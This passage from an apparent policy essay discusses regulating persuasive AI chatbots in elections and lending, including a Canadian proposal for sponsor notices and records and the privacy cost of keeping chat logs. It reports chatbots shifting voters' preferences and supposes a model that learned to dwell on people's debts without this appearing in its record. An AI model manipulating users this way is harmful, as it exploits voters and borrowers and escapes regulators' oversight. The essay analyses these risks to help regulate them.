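A clause on distribution might read: "A company that carries messages from automated systems to the public must verify who sends them, assess the risk of manipulation and take reasonable steps to reduce it." The clause could apply to messages about both loans and votes, and the carrier would not have to decide whether a message was true. The FCC's settlement with Lingo Telecom over the fake Biden calls shows that such a duty can work. But a chatbot on a campaign's or lender's own website has no separate distributor for the clause to cover. Signals for voters would not reach the chatbot's users either, unless their browser or phone delivered them.

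The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) argues that the United States could learn from the EU's platform rules because they require yearly risk assessments and give approved researchers access to data, but that an American version would face serious obstacles, including strong protection for anonymous political speech. Constitutional concerns also led Huang and Liu to narrow their proposal.

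### Notices backed by records

Critics of disclosure usually object that it is too weak, because people ignore notices or remain persuadable after reading them. The form of a notice makes a difference. When Smith and colleagues tested an early version of their interface, people rarely used a detailed panel beside the chat but did read short tags under individual messages. The final version greatly reduced the chatbot's influence. However, a law forcing campaigns to add such tags would face American limits on compelled speech.

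*Governing AI Persuasion*, a Canadian proposal by Lin, combines simple notices with records for the regulator. It draws on experiments Lin helped to run during Canada's 2025 election, in which one in 11 voters who talked to a chatbot supporting Mark Carney switched their stated preference to him. Canadian law treats an online message as advertising only if someone pays to place it, or normally would. A chatbot on a party's own website is therefore not covered by the rules on naming the sponsor, although its cost can count towards the party's spending limit.

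Under Lin's proposal, partisan chatbots would have to disclose year-round that they are AI and who sponsors them. During election periods, the sponsor would also have to keep a written record of what the chatbot may promote or oppose, which claims it must not make, and when it should refer a problem to someone else. Election authorities could demand this record. A missing notice or record would itself be a breach, so nobody would need to show that the chatbot had changed a vote.

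Lin contrasts elections with a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay for its website chatbot's misleading advice. Harm to democracy is harder to calculate than the customer's loss was, which is a reason to write duties that apply before harm occurs. A legislature could put the same duties on lenders with few changes. Courts in Europe and the United States would probably accept the sponsor notice for both lenders and campaigns, but the record would be harder to defend for American campaigns because it would require them to reveal part of their strategy to officials.

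The written account would also show only what the campaign meant its chatbot to do. If the model had learned in training to dwell on people's debts, the account might omit it, and the regulator would need the conversations. Keeping them would create a large file of voters' fears and political opinions. The U.S. House bill would stop government bodies from demanding chat logs without a wiretap warrant, which would protect voters' privacy but hide much of the evidence of manipulation. Users could still hand over their own logs, and inspectors could pose as users.
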